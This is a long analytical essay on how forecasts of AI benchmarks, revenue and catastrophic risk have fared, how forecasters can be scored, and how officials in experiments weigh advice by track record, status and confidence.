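Comparisons between forecasters are harder to game. In 2008 Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein considered two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. An official can identify the informed one by checking which gave the higher probability to what happened, unless their forecasts are so similar that the choice hardly matters. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart published a related test the same year. It checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each forecast that the other made. An ignorant forecaster can adjust to her own past errors, but she can't reliably beat a rival who has real information. A simple comparison of scores will still produce a winner even if neither forecaster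 knows anything.

AI forecasters are unlikely to use Foster and Vohra's method, because choosing easy questions is a much simpler way to look good. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits (48%), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Few publishers of AI predictions check themselves at all, but a hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because 48% would be excellent for unlikely events and poor for nearly certain ones.

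### Forecasts of AI benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows forecasters to be compared on the same questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts spent four months forecasting and debating in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

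The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the Olympiad and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

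Progress in large language models drove the results on all four questions. Counted as a single surprise, those results favour the experts over the superforecasters by roughly 2.5 to 1. If the questions were independent, the ratio would be about 65 to 1.

The forecasters overestimated progress on cheap green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply cautious about technology. Experts, for example, expected such machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes in 2024, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

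The institute's standing panel also underestimated AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert surveyed in November and December 2025 expected the best system to solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which a reader commenting on the post noted was 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, the score is only a rough measure of ability, but the experts were still wrong about the score they were asked to forecast.

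A survey of forecasts for 2025 came much closer. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI analysed their answers:

| Quantity, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
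| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These were good forecasts of fast-changing benchmark scores. While the survey was under way, FrontierMath stood at 2%, or 24% with OpenAI's new model, o3. The worst benchmark error was on Cybench, where some respondents had reasoned that companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

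The survey's respondents differed from the forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. People with those views may simply have been right about this one year. The survey also took place more than two years after the tournament, when forecasters had seen how fast benchmark scores could rise. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the respondents had better judgement or better timing.

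### Forecasts of risk, revenue and public concern

A regulator will usually care more about consequences than benchmark scores, and the same 421 people predicted consequences less well. They were probably among the people most optimistic about the pace of AI, yet they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. The survey gave them an outdated starting revenue figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI calculates that even the correct figure, multiplied by the two- to threefold growth many respondents assumed, would have given at most $19.2 billion.

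Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge skill, but the 30% forecast matters most for safety. Many respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with little training create a CBRN threat.

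Respondents to these questions were also forecasting OpenAI's decisions, because OpenAI wrote the levels and decided when its models had reached them. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before the year ended, so nobody could score the 40% that respondents had given it.

Epoch AI wrote its analysis with AI Digest, which ran the survey, and the AI Futures Project, whose view of the future the questions partly reflect. The analysis was therefore not independent, but anyone can check the arithmetic against the published forecasts and outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute also scored its own tournament. Its chief scientist, Tetlock, made superforecasters famous, but the results were unflattering to them, so the institute is less likely to have skewed the scoring in their favour. Sarma and colleagues say that AI forecasting lacks, among other things, resolved forecasts and independent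 validation.

Outside readers can catch errors that organisers miss. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel, it reported the answers to one question as a plain probability, although the question had asked panellists to predict one another's later views. It corrected the report after readers objected.

### The time horizon as a target

METR's time horizon has become a common target for AI forecasts because METR, rather than the forecasters, measures it and updates it as new models appear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the public's median forecast for the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year was 3 hours. METR's figure for the preview of Mythos, 3 hours 6 minutes, exceeded that before the survey closed. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were slightly higher and had not yet been exceeded, with more than seven months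 of the year left.

Forecasts for longer tasks may be even less accurate. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. If the horizon kept doubling about every seven months, METR's average since 2019, it would grow from 3.1 hours to 8 in under ten months, reaching that level in early 2027. The expert median is plausible only if progress slows sharply or METR becomes unable to measure such long tasks.

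Forecasts are hard to score when the benchmark changes or contains errors. METR has revised its set of tasks, so a forecast made on the old version needs adjusting before it can be compared with a result on the new one. SWE-bench Verified had a worse fault. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI had put the error rate at 5% to 10% and doubted that bad questions explained why scores stopped at 81%. Given the audit, the people who forecast 88% may have judged the models correctly and missed because the tests were faulty.

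Even an accurate forecast may concern the wrong quantity. The 2025 survey's forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, but the experts and superforecasters in METR (2025) agreed that better-than-human scores on the benchmark's day-long tasks would tell them little about whether AI was about to speed up AI research threefold. They gave more weight to success at month-long research projects.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

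*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to grade because it was a story rather than a set of probabilities, so it can't be given a Brier score. One of its authors, Eli Lifland, said in the podcast episode *50* (AXRP, 2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. Its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being entirely right, so a few wrong details don't discredit it.

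*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) grades the scenario's quantitative predictions by pace. A quantity that changed as fast as predicted scored 1, and one that changed half as fast scored 0.5. Overall, quantitative progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. AI Futures Project judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace, but acknowledged that some had been easy and that the leading US companies were much closer together than it had expected.

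The 65% depends on choices the authors made after seeing the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to stop that subject from dominating. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors explain the choice and report all these figures. They chose the less flattering method, which counts in their favour.

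Their grade for time horizons is less clear. The measured 80% horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. The first number is a fair test of the model, but 0.66 is the relevant number for an official who read the scenario in April 2025 and planned around the graph.

In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of that change may come from its removal of the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It described its prediction about public concern over AI as its biggest error, and suggested that it might have picked the wrong survey question to measure that concern.

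So these forecasters erred in different directions. The tournament's participants and the institute's panel expected too little progress on AI benchmarks, and *AI 2027* described too much. An official who averaged all their forecasts might have done better than one who relied on any single group, but there are too few records to be confident of that.

### Whether superforecasters beat experts

Superforecasters owe much of their reputation to a claim that these amateurs beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by 30%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023), by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, traces the claim to an unsourced leak to the *Washington Post* and, behind it, an unpublished study that found a 35% difference. That study gave more weight to amateurs with good past records, but weighted the analysts by how confident they felt. In a fair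 comparison, the amateurs' advantage shrank to 10% and was not statistically significant.

Leech and Yagudin run a research consultancy, and Yagudin also helps lead a forecasting group, so they would have benefited from finding a larger advantage for forecasters. They still suspect that the best forecasters beat experts without forecasting training by 10% or more. Their other evidence is mixed. Across 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. But US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine notable in early December 2021, well before Metaculus users put the probability above 50% in mid-February 2022.

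The 2022 tournament had no clear winner either. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy on the 38 resolved questions. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Such rules do well when quantities change slowly or unlikely events don't happen, as was the case for many of the questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

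A regulator could therefore ask any forecaster to predict more accurately than a trend line before paying for her advice. A trend line is easy to draw and can be used to predict the same things, so an ignorant forecaster would find the comparison hard to game.

Leech and Yagudin give a good reason to prefer scored forecasters to experts, even if both are equally accurate on average. An official can look up which forecasters are best, but experts usually have publications and titles instead of scores. The official may therefore be choosing between one of the best forecasters and an average expert.

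In an invented example, an average expert would score 0.20 and an average forecaster 0.21, which is slightly worse. True skill among forecasters has a standard deviation of 0.02. An official scores ten forecasters on 100 questions each, with the same scatter of 0.15 per question as before, and picks the one with the best score. That forecaster's true score will average about 0.185, clearly better than the expert's. If the official has only ten questions per forecaster, the winner's true score will average about 0.198, barely better than the expert's.

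Leech and Yagudin acknowledge limits to the argument. In very technical subjects, people without training may not understand the question. Researchers have also rarely compared top forecasters with top experts. If an official knows who the best expert is, scores for everyone else may not help her much.

### Probabilities of human extinction

Choosing forecasters by their scores works only if the questions with known answers resemble the question the official cares about. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that for human extinction they don't. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, starts from the principle that a government must be able to explain its reasons before it restricts people's freedom. A forecaster who offers only a number and a good record hasn't given the government reasons it can explain.

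A forecaster might justify a probability with past cases, theory or personal judgement. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. An astronomer can estimate the danger from large asteroids by combining physics with data on small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and politics will develop. Forecasts of extinction by AI therefore rest on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

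Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't show which forecasters to believe, because ordinary scores hardly penalise someone who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. For a 95% chance that the first scores better, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score.

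Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and chance variation in the questions outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, the requirement would fall to around 100,000 under either rule, and only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. So exaggerated tail risks can be detected in principle, for example by an insurer with thousands of similar policies. But nobody can assemble a thousand events that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for that case.

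They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add a weaker argument that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range because a logarithmic rule penalizes very low forecasts so heavily. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% would do best to report 5.05%, but that is the average of the two, which is exactly what the cost-loss rule requires.

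The tournament's results mostly support the essay. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks was close to zero, so picking the most accurate participants would not have helped an official choose an extinction estimate. In the 2025 survey, too, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. However, the resolved questions don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that domain experts forecast worse than superforecasters, which is their reason for saying that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. On the AI questions, the superforecasters did worse than the experts.

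A reader commenting below the essay fairly objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a reasonable political principle, but a person who fears extinction more than overregulation may not share it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, where a track record can show skill.

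Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the tournament, argues for publishing the numbers anyway. He says that people who debate AI policy in Congress already assume the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. The figures from experts and accurate forecasters may both be wrong, but other people can then say whether they are more or less worried and explain why. He concedes that researchers don't yet know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

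He has described a later study that shows the value and limits of this approach. The institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and the others at about 0.1%. They looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring the two sides closer. Even the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. A few more years of scored forecasts would therefore probably leave these people almost as far apart as before.

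The forecasts did show that much of the dispute between the worried group and the sceptics was about when AI would become dangerous. When asked about the next 1,000 years, and about a broader set of outcomes that included the death of half of humanity, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. An official who had heard only the estimates for 2100 could easily have concluded that the sceptics saw almost no danger.

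## Laboratory experiments: how people weigh status against past accuracy

Scoring past forecasts shows which forecasters deserve attention, but it has no effect if officials prefer famous ones. Psychologists have studied how people use advice through an experimental design called the judge-adviser system, in which a participant estimates a quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own.

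Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that participants moved, on average, 39% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's (a mean weight of advice of 0.39). They compare this with 0.5, the best weight if the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent.

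The shortfall adds little error when the participant and adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent. Averaging their estimates equally cuts the participant's expected squared error to 50% of what it was, while giving the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.39 cuts it to 0.61² + 0.39², or 52%. The shortfall matters more when the adviser is clearly better. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, the best weight for the adviser's estimate is 0.8.

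But the calculation assumes that everyone moves 39% of the way toward the advice. If 39% of people adopted the advice outright and the rest ignored it, the average weight would be the same but the average error would not fall. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues looked for this split in over 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare, but the results varied a lot between studies, and in some, people rejected advice more often than they compromised.

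Bailey and colleagues found that participants' knowledge about the adviser affected the weight they gave to advice more than any other factor the researchers could test. The average weight was 0.48 for advisers whom the experimenters presented as good, 0.37 for those they described neutrally and 0.32 for those they presented as poor. Participants' age, sex and national culture made no detectable difference, although few studies included children or people over 65. When participants knew nothing useful about the adviser, they gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain matters, such as stock forecasts (0.55), than to advice on questions with a definite answer (0.35).

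The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their own estimate. Himmelstein (2022) describes an experiment in which people estimated the distances between European capitals and discounted advice that was either very close to their own estimate or very far from it. An official who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% may therefore give less weight to a forecast of 25% than to one of 2%, whoever makes it.

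### A good record or a good title

Bailey and colleagues grouped together advisers with impressive titles and advisers with impressive records. Önkal and colleagues tested the two separately.

In an experiment on how an adviser's past accuracy affects the use of advice, 107 business students in Turkey saw charts of 12 unnamed stocks. One group also saw an adviser's forecasts of the next week's prices, which missed by 2.94% on average, while another saw forecasts that missed by 14.94%. A control group saw the charts and outcomes without any advice. All three groups then forecast prices for 12 new stocks, received identical advice of middling accuracy, and could revise their forecasts.

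The students had strong evidence against the bad adviser. Each forecast came with a range that was supposed to contain the price 90% of the time, but only two of the bad adviser's 12 ranges did. If the ranges had been that reliable and the errors independent, the chance that two or fewer would have contained the price was less than one in 100 million.

To test the effect of status, Önkal and colleagues gave another 93 students advice on the same 12 new stocks, without any record of the source's past accuracy. They told one group that the advice came from a well-known financial analyst, told another that it came from a taxi driver, and told a control group nothing about the source.

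| What students knew about the adviser | Average revision of own forecast | Advice shift (signed) | Weight of advice (unsigned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good record | 4.37% | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Bad record | 2.91% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| No record (control) | 2.76% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Financial analyst | 4.86% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Taxi driver | 2.75% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| No label (control) | 4.10% | 0.40 | 0.43 |

When the source had a good record, students revised their forecasts more, and moved them closer to the advice, than the control group did. A bad record made no difference on either measure. Status showed the opposite pattern. The analyst's advice influenced students no more than an unnamed source's did, while the taxi driver's influenced them less, although this last difference was not quite statistically significant for weight of advice (p = 0.07).

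The result for track records also depends on how weight is measured. The unsigned weights of 0.44, 0.42 and 0.39 don't differ significantly. In the bad-record group, the gap between the unsigned weight of 0.42 and the signed weight of 0.18 must come from people who revised their estimates away from the advice.

Önkal and colleagues explain the status result by "truth bias", the tendency to assume that a message is true unless there is a reason to doubt it. In their view, students assumed that unlabelled advice was competent, so the label "financial analyst" added little, but "taxi driver" gave them a reason for doubt. They explain the result for past accuracy by saying that neither the control group nor the bad-record group had any reason to trust the adviser, so both relied mainly on their own forecasts.

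These explanations are hard to reconcile, because both control groups received advice from an unknown source on the same stocks, yet one apparently trusted it by default and the other didn't. The table suggests a simpler explanation. In both experiments, students revised their forecasts by well over 4% for a credible adviser and by a little under 3% for a discredited one, but the control group revised by 2.76% in the experiment on records and 4.10% in the experiment on status. The control group in the record experiment had already studied 12 charts and outcomes without an adviser, which may have made its members more confident in their own judgement. If so, the apparent difference between records and status comes from the control groups.

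The meta-analysis doesn't settle whether a good description of an adviser changes the weight people give the advice more than a bad one does. Its raw averages suggest that a good description raises the weight by 0.11 and a bad one lowers it by 0.05. After a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished, the average weights are 0.41 with a good description, 0.36 with none and 0.29 with a bad one, so the bad description has the slightly larger effect. It is safer to conclude that people distinguish credible advisers from discredited ones than to say where an unknown adviser falls between them.

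### When people know both

In two further experiments, Önkal and colleagues gave people both a record and a label, in all four combinations. One used 65 students. The other used 82 professionals who regularly gave or received financial advice, in sectors such as banking, energy and defence. The weights of advice were:

| Adviser | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a good record | 0.45 | 0.45 |
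| Analyst with a bad record | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver with a good record | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver with a bad record | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Students gave almost twice as much weight to a taxi driver with a good record as to an analyst with a bad one, while professionals weighted them about equally. Önkal and colleagues conclude that non-experts who know a forecaster's record largely use it in place of status, while professionals add status and record together.

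The researchers offer several reasons why the record had such a strong effect on students. It bore directly on the task and appeared in the same kind of chart that the students were using to forecast. Students also spent 12 charts learning the record, but only a moment reading the label. They saw the label after the record, so the effect wasn't simply due to the record being the last thing they saw. Professionals may have paid more attention to an adviser's status because they were conscious of their own, and experience may have taught them not to be surprised when a well-known analyst forecasts badly.

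The averages suggest that students and professionals differed more in their response to a good record than in their response to high status. A good record added 0.21 to the weight among students and about 0.10 among professionals. High status added 0.06 among students and about 0.09 among professionals. The effect of status was statistically significant only among the professionals, but with 15 to 18 students for each combination of record and status, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.06. With samples this small, even the difference in response to the record may be partly chance.

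Professionals may have had good reason to discount the record. Önkal and colleagues point out that past accuracy is a poor guide to future accuracy in stock forecasting. People who work in finance are likely to know this. The professionals were also less predictable than the students, since 28% of their responses moved away from the advice or overshot it, compared with 11% of the students'. The weights in the table leave out these responses.

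### Confidence when nobody checks

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether an adviser without a record can persuade people by sounding confident. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess the weights of people in head-and-shoulders photographs. Participants knew that their adviser had seen the whole body. The adviser gave a ten-pound range for each photograph and was either very confident in it (95% on average) or hesitant (30%). For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each guess.

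With this feedback, participants gave accurate advisers a weight of 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. The advisers' confidence made no significant difference to these weights, but it did affect how participants rated the advisers afterwards. On a five-point scale, confident advisers who had been wrong scored 2.23, and hesitant ones who had been equally wrong scored 2.84.

Sah and colleagues then repeated the task with 377 people and varied their access to feedback. Some participants got it free, some got none, and some could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy.

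| Feedback on the adviser | Weight, confident adviser | Weight, hesitant adviser | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | Accuracy |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Confidence |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 | Confidence |

Without feedback, people adopted a confident adviser's estimate almost completely. Yet they rated confident advisers only slightly more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 against 3.20). An official who says she is sceptical of a confident forecaster may therefore still be moving toward that forecaster's number.

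Advisers' confidence also made people less likely to check their advice. When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with a hesitant adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Buyers then gave both kinds of adviser about the same weight. People who never bought feedback gave confident advisers a weight of 0.83 and hesitant ones 0.42, though people who choose to check may differ from others in many ways.

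Refusing to pay for feedback may have been sensible. A participant could earn at most two tickets per photograph, and feedback cost one and arrived too late to improve the guess she had just made. An official who would need a week to reconstruct a forecaster's record faces a similar choice, and may reasonably decide to spend the week on other work.

### The same forecast from trusted and distrusted sources

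Alt, Lassen and Marshall tested economic forecasts on a much larger and more varied sample in *Credible Sources and Sophisticated Voters*. In a telephone survey in early 2013, they randomly assigned 5,705 working-age Danes to hear either an unemployment forecast for that year or no forecast. The forecast was either almost 7% or around 5%, and the interviewer attributed it to the central bank, the government or the main opposition party. In the group that heard no forecast, 67% trusted the central bank, 27% the opposition party and 17% the government.

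Unemployment was 6.5%, but people who heard no forecast expected 9.0% on average. A 7% forecast lowered that average by 1.12 percentage points when it came from the central bank, 0.92 when it came from the opposition and 0.85 when it came from the government. A 5% forecast lowered it by 1.66, 1.34 and 1.22 points, respectively. The government's forecasts therefore had about three-quarters of the effect of the central bank's, although only a quarter as many people trusted the government.

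The interviewers asked people to "assume" that the source had made the forecast, which may have led them to think less about who made it, weakening the source's effect. They used this wording for ethical reasons, because the central bank had published only the 7% forecast. Alt and colleagues dropped the word "assume" for one group that heard the central bank's 7% forecast and found no difference, but they did not run this check for the political parties.

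Better-informed voters paid closer attention to motives. Alt and colleagues classed 3,172 people as politically sophisticated because they knew the current unemployment rate to within 1.5 points. Without a forecast, this group expected unemployment of 7.1%. Hearing a forecast of 7% from the government hardly changed that, but hearing it from the opposition lowered their estimate by 0.23 points, to slightly below the forecast. An opposition party gains from bad economic news, so these voters may have thought the true figure would be lower than the party's forecast, which is the kind of correction the cheap-talk models predict. Less sophisticated voters responded almost identically to the two parties.

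The survey also measured whether changes in people's expectations affected how they planned to vote. Among sophisticated voters, each one-point fall in expected unemployment made them 6 percentage points more likely to intend to vote for the governing coalition. The other voters changed their expectations more, but this had no detectable effect on their voting intentions. A forecast can therefore have its largest effect on the beliefs of people who are less likely to act on it.

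### From stock prices to AI risk

None of these experiments used a forecast about AI, so we can only infer how their results apply to AI. The biggest difference is feedback. Önkal and colleagues' students saw 12 outcomes in one sitting. An official could see 12 outcomes of AI benchmark forecasts in a year or two if she followed enough benchmarks, but she may never see one for a forecast of catastrophe. With no outcomes to judge by, like the students who saw only a label or the people who guessed weights without feedback, she would have to rely on status and confidence. Sah and colleagues make a similar point about politicians and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague, conditional or distant to check.

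If the experiments are a guide, adding a Nobel laureate to an already respectable list of signatories helps a campaign less than its organizers might expect. In the status experiment, participants gave the analyst only 0.07 more weight than an unnamed source, and the taxi driver 0.16 less. Opponents who persuade officials that a forecaster is an amateur, or is serving somebody's interests, may reduce her influence more than her supporters can raise it. However, these differences depend on the control group, which can vary a lot, as it did in the two experiments by Önkal and colleagues.

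Forecasters who are honest about uncertainty may be at a disadvantage when officials can't see forecasters' track records. A careful forecaster might put the risk of some disaster between 0.1% and 10%, while a less careful one calls it certain or impossible. Like the hesitant adviser, the careful forecaster would fare better if officials could see both records.

A forecaster could build a record on benchmark forecasts and hope that officials then trust her more on catastrophic risk. The stock experiments don't show whether this would work, because the record and the later advice both concerned prices one week ahead. Officials might ignore a benchmark record as irrelevant, or trust it too much, since accuracy on resolved questions has been only weakly related to people's long-term risk estimates. Önkal and colleagues advise organisers of expert panels to withhold records that don't reliably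 predict future accuracy, and suggest that the reasoning behind a forecast may be a better guide to its quality.

The laboratory participants saw price forecasts for unnamed stocks, without any reasoning. AI forecasts usually come with arguments, and an official who finds the argument convincing may care less about who made it. She may also have a policy to defend, whereas no participant had publicly committed to a price. Regulators usually decide in groups too, and Bailey and colleagues excluded group decisions from their analysis. It isn't clear whether these differences together would raise or lower the weight given to a forecast.

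Officials and company executives probably resemble the professionals more than the students, so they may not let a good record make up for low status. But even the least credible adviser in that experiment, a taxi driver with a bad record, received an average weight of 0.26, more than twice the 0.11 that the hypothetical agency needed to justify its $200 million measure. The most credible adviser received 0.45, less than half of what the developer needed. If people gave AI forecasts similar weights, the agency would usually have reason to act regardless of who made the forecast, while the developer would rarely have reason to act even if the forecast came from the best forecaster.

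## Experiments with officials and elected politicians

The finance professionals in Önkal and colleagues' last experiment took an adviser's status into account even after seeing his record. Government analysts similarly take into account who wrote a piece of research, even when they can read it themselves. In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) asked policy analysts in British Columbia's provincial government to judge the credibility of research summaries on the minimum wage and income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly reassigned the authorship, so a think tank's work might appear under an academic's name. The analysts considered summaries attributed to academics substantially more credible than those attributed to think tanks or advocacy groups, whatever the summary contained.

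A version of the experiment with 701 analysts in four provinces gave a similar result. Doberstein (2016), in *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, describes the pattern as a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups.

In line with the cheap-talk models, an analyst who can't check everything has some reason to discount organisations that want a particular policy. But accurate organisations get discounted too. METR, Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute are not universities, and an analyst who thinks of them as think tanks may discount their forecasts before looking at their scores. Publishing with a university might reduce the discount, though it would not make their forecasts more accurate.

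The British Columbia analysts only rated credibility, however, and Sah and colleagues found in an experiment that such ratings can poorly predict how closely people follow advice. So we don't know how much the analysts would have changed their advice to a minister.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment with an AI think tank suggests that such a group attracts more attention with its content than with its credentials. Emails containing expert information drew 28% more engagement from state legislative offices than emails about the think tank's background, and emails containing a story drew 34% more. Offices responded equally well whether the email presented AI as an ethical issue or as a matter of economic competition. Engagement with both stories and expert information was higher in more professional legislatures and in states with less previous experience of AI. But the experiment took place in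 late 2021, according to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), a year before the release of ChatGPT, when legislators probably received far fewer emails about AI.

### How far officials move

Most experiments with officials use research findings about what a policy did somewhere else. *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers* (Nakajima, 2021) came closer to testing forecasts. It asked 2,079 US state and local education officials to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in a poor urban district. Some then saw other officials' forecast of a 0.04 standard deviation gain (95% interval −0.04 to 0.12), while others saw researchers' forecast of a 0.25 standard deviation gain (95% interval 0.16 to 0.34).

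Officials gave the researchers' forecast a weight of 0.36 and their peers' forecast a weight of 0.25. The two forecasts' intervals were almost equally wide, so stated precision doesn't explain the difference. The source may explain it, since 60% of officials had said beforehand that they most wanted to see the researchers' forecast and only 34% had chosen their peers'. However, the forecast numbers also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the source.

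Brazilian officials gave research a similar weight. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues recruited 764 officials from 579 municipalities, almost half of them mayors. Each official predicted how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. They could then exchange some of their tickets in a prize lottery for the result of a real trial in Jamaica, Colombia or the United States. On average they were willing to give up 45 of their 100 tickets, worth perhaps $36. When revising their predictions, they gave the first study they saw a weight of 0.37 and the second 0.26.

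The average in laboratory studies of advice is 0.39, so these officials don't seem much more stubborn or more deferential than the students in those studies. (The researchers calculated the averages in different ways, so the comparison is rough.)

But individual officials differed greatly from this average. In Brazil, 28% of officials did not change their estimates at all, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% overshot it. Only 43% ended up between their original estimate and the study's. Some of this is due to rounding, because officials could report their beliefs only in steps of 0.1. Even so, the average official's weight of 0.37 doesn't guarantee that the hypothetical agency will give the forecast the weight of 0.11 it needs. If one person makes the agency's decision, there may be a substantial chance that this person won't move towards the forecast at all.

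Party loyalty does not seem to stop policymakers from accepting expert evidence. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented US local and state policymakers with established expert findings on three contested policies: needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified organisms and rent control. Some findings were more welcome to Republicans and others to Democrats. Policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the findings, whichever party they favoured.

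Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a later experiment that compared strong and weak evidence. Daniel Bergan and three colleagues recruited 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, council members and school board members. The officials read about policies favoured by the left, such as rent control, or by the right, such as stand-your-ground laws on self-defence. Evidence from several large studies raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while a small study or an anecdote barely changed it.

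Ideology affected how some officials judged the evidence. For example, conservatives found even strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive. Strong evidence still raised overall support for every policy. AI forecasts may be less likely to persuade officials across party lines, because an official who dislikes a forecast can point out that the event hasn't happened yet.

### Good news and bad news

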